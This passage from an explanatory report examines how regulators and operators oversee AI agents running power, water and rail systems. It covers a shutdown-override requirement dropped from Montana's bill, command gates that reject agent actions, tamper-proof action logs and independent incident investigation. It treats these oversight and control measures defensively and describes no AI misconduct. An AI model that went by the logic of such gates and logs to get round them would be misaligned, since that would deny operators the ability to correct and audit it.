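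Montana's original bill was much stronger. It would have required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time", according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The earlier text from the Montana Legislature (2025) also required a fallback and a plan for running the facility without the AI, with annual reviews and tests. Operators would also have had to consider the disruption that a shutdown might cause, which was sensible because stopping a power or water network can do a lot of harm. Legislators removed all of these requirements before the bill passed. A written policy may make a careful operator think through the risks, but a tested way to disconnect the AI would have been far more useful. New Hampshire considered its own Right to Compute Act, but it did not become law, according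 to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

### NERC and the high-voltage grid

NERC's reliability standards are binding, and violations can lead to large fines. A company is as responsible when an AI agent violates a standard, for example by pushing the grid past an operating limit, as when an employee does. One standard requires companies to staff real-time operating positions with NERC-certified people. An AI agent can't fill such a position, but the standard doesn't stop a certified operator from supervising an agent that issues most of the commands.

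NERC has dealt with AI mainly through education. It published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, which the American Public Power Association summarizes. In March 2026, Texas RE (2026), the regional body that monitors compliance in Texas, gave the industry a talk on uses of AI in grid operations and ways to reduce the risks. Neither the paper nor the talk requires anyone to test an agent, restrict it or record what it does. NERC's standards also leave out most local distribution lines, where solar panels, batteries and car chargers connect and where utilities may want agents most.

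### Functional-safety standards

Engineers who design protection systems often follow IEC 61508, an international standard for functional safety, or a version adapted to their industry. It has four safety levels, like those of the Cambrian signaling system. For a system that works continuously, the lowest level allows less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and the highest less than one per 100 million. Since $n$ trials without a failure give an upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure rate, an operator who relied only on experience would need 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure to support even the lowest level. Engineers normally combine testing with analysis of the design, but that analysis is difficult for a neural network. The 2010 edition of the standard advises against using AI to correct faults at the upper three levels.

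TR 5469 (2024), a technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, is more permissive. It sorts uses of AI by how directly they affect safety, and AI technologies by how far existing methods can verify them. It offers guidance, not requirements that an inspector could check, and the two bodies have been working on a successor.

The usual way to comply is to keep AI out of the protection system and let it run only the ordinary controls. This is sound, but it can hide a change in risk. Engineers call each occasion when the protection system has to act a demand. If demands are infrequent, then roughly

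$$\text{accidents per year} = \text{demands per year} \times \text{chance that protection fails}$$

Suppose the protection system fails once in every 100 times it is needed. With a conventional controller, it is needed once every 10 years, so an accident occurs about once in 1,000 years. If an operator replaces the controller with an AI agent and the protection is then needed once a year, an accident occurs about once in 100 years. The protection system is unchanged and its certificate is still valid, but accidents are ten times as likely. An operator should therefore redo the safety calculation whenever an agent replaces a controller, and count how often the protection acts afterward.

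### What a useful record contains

Counting demands, like several other jobs, depends on good records. The EU Act requires logs, and CISA and its partners recommend recording an AI system's timestamped inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines. Investigating a wrong command requires somewhat more information. The table shows a made-up entry for an agent that opens the direct line in the three-bus grid, where the detour can carry 70 MW.

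| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Data read | Load at bus 3: 60 MW, from the 5:40 p.m. estimate. Detour rating: 70 MW, from the March ratings file |
| Command proposed | Open the direct line, 5:42:10 p.m. |
| Check result | Gate approved. Predicted flow on the detour: 60 MW |
| Approver | Operator on shift, by name, after 12 seconds |
| Outcome | Breaker open at 5:42:31. Measured flow on the detour: 72 MW |
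| Software version | Agent's model, prompt and tools. Gate software. Network model of June 3 |

With this entry, an investigator can see within minutes that the gate's arithmetic was right and the load estimate was wrong, and can then search for every other command that relied on the same estimate. Without the first row, the investigator would know only that an approved command had overloaded a line. The 12-second approval time is also useful, because an operator who approves every command that quickly is probably not checking much.

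The record should include the commands that the gate rejected. In Joo and Kim's trial, the gate rejected 25 of 61 commands, and a log of completed actions would have shown none of those 25. A rising share of rejections can be a sign of trouble long before a bad command gets through. The LLM's own explanation is also worth keeping as a lead, but it can't replace the data.

Storage is rarely an obstacle to keeping records. At 100 kilobytes per decision, an agent that acts every five minutes would need around 10 gigabytes a year. The EU's minimum retention period of six months is too short for faults that stay hidden longer. The software error behind the Hong Kong train collision was introduced 20 months before the crash. Clocks also have to be synchronized. In the data from the 2003 North American blackout they often were not, so investigators had to work out the order of events. Records should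 be stored where the agent cannot alter them and protected from outsiders. CISA and its partners count network diagrams and operating sequences among the data that attackers value most, and a complete action log reveals much of both.

### New York's audit of utilities

Few utilities may be keeping records like these. The expert who spoke to Wilden said that most of them could not retrace an AI system's steps, but this was one person's judgment, not a survey result. Similarly, Geller (2026), in *Companies are failing to keep up with AI’s sprawl*, reports that three-quarters of organizations say they do not fully oversee the accounts that AI agents and other AI tools use. That figure covers organizations in general, and utilities could be better or worse.

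New York's Public Service Commission began the audit that Walton reported with an order on September 17, 2026. Utilities must file a complete inventory of their AI uses and disclose their AI policies, which the commission will compare with accepted governance frameworks, according to Utility Dive (2026). They must also state whether each system uses conventional machine learning or generative AI. Reports are due twice a year, with the first due within 60 days, or about mid-November, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

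New York's regulators wrote that the real extent of AI in the state's utilities "remains unclear", so an inventory is a sensible start. Voluntary disclosure can leave large gaps. South Carolina's Santee Cooper has announced that it will use AI agents to "execute multi-step processes autonomously" but declined to tell Utility Dive which processes. A New York utility would have to give its regulator that information.

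But an inventory does not show whether a utility could explain a particular decision. The commission could test this with little effort by asking the utility to reconstruct a few randomly chosen AI-assisted decisions from the previous month. If the utility takes three weeks or can't do it, it will have discovered the problem before an accident.

### Who investigates a failure

Good records help only if someone competent reads them after a failure. Networks vary widely in how well they investigate failures, as the table shows.

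| Failure | Main source of the public account | Relation to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Merrimack Valley gas explosions | NTSB | Independent federal agency |
| Missing speed restrictions in Wales | RAIB | Independent government agency |
| Iberian blackout | Panel that ENTSO-E convened | Experts from grid operators and regulators |
| Fluoride overfeed in Sandy | Law firm | Hired by the city that ran the well |
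| Montgomery County signal failure | County staff | The operator itself |
| Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout | Waymo's filing and city records | The company, and a city with complaints against it |
| November 2026 ground stop | FAA | The operator, which is also the safety regulator |

American aviation, rail and pipeline companies must promptly notify the authorities of serious accidents, and the NTSB can demand records and question witnesses. The company under investigation usually contributes technical experts, but the NTSB alone writes the conclusions. It can't impose fines or rules, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. This separation from blame makes it easier for people to admit mistakes. Britain's RAIB works similarly, and it investigated the Cambrian incident even though nobody was hurt.

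Nothing comparable exists for AI. Volunteers compile the AI Incident Database from news reports. US road-safety regulators require companies to report certain crashes of driverless cars. A California law requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it targets catastrophic risks, not errors such as an agent misjudging a chlorine dose. An American water utility whose agent nearly put too much chlorine in a town's water might not have to tell anyone that AI was involved.

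The best argument for extending independent investigation is that operators using the same model share its faults. If an agent at one utility misreads a common type of sensor data, 50 others may be about to make the same error, and their operators will learn of it only if someone publishes the cause. Operators also have reasons to keep investigations narrow. Montgomery County never found out why its part had failed, because replacing it got the signals working. Outsiders without legal powers can't make up for this. In the Senate inquiry into robotaxis, all seven companies withheld how often their cars needed help.

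Opponents can point out that AI agents control very little live infrastructure, so a new agency would have few cases and little chance to build expertise. Investigations are also slow: the NTSB took about a year to report on the Merrimack Valley gas explosions, and a utility might replace its AI model several times in that period. Detailed public reports could help attackers, and reporting duties already overlap. Opponents can also object that if only failures involving AI get a thorough public investigation, AI will look more dangerous than the conventional equipment it replaces, even where it is safer.

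Cost is a good reason not to create a new agency, but existing investigators could take the cases. The NTSB is already examining how a Waymo car came to pass a school bus. A slow investigation can still be useful, because its lasting findings tend to concern sensors, fallbacks and procedures, which stay in place when the model changes. Investigators can publish those findings and withhold network diagrams.

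The best way to address the worry about unfair comparison is to require reports based on the harm, whether or not AI was involved. An operator often can't tell in the first hours whether AI contributed, and should not be the only one to decide. US utilities already have to report to the Department of Energy when more than 50,000 customers lose power for an hour or longer. The Department could use the report form to ask whether an AI system had advised on or issued any relevant command, and require the utility to preserve the records if so. The same question would suit reports on gas, water and rail failures.

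Near misses need a different arrangement, because nobody outside the control room knows they happened. Pilots and air traffic controllers can report theirs in confidence to a NASA program, and a report often protects them from a penalty for an unintentional violation. A similar program for control rooms could collect reports of wrong commands that a gate or an alert operator stopped. Because it would depend on the candor of the staff, the program could not show how often such errors occur, but it could warn other operators about a fault before it affects their equipment.
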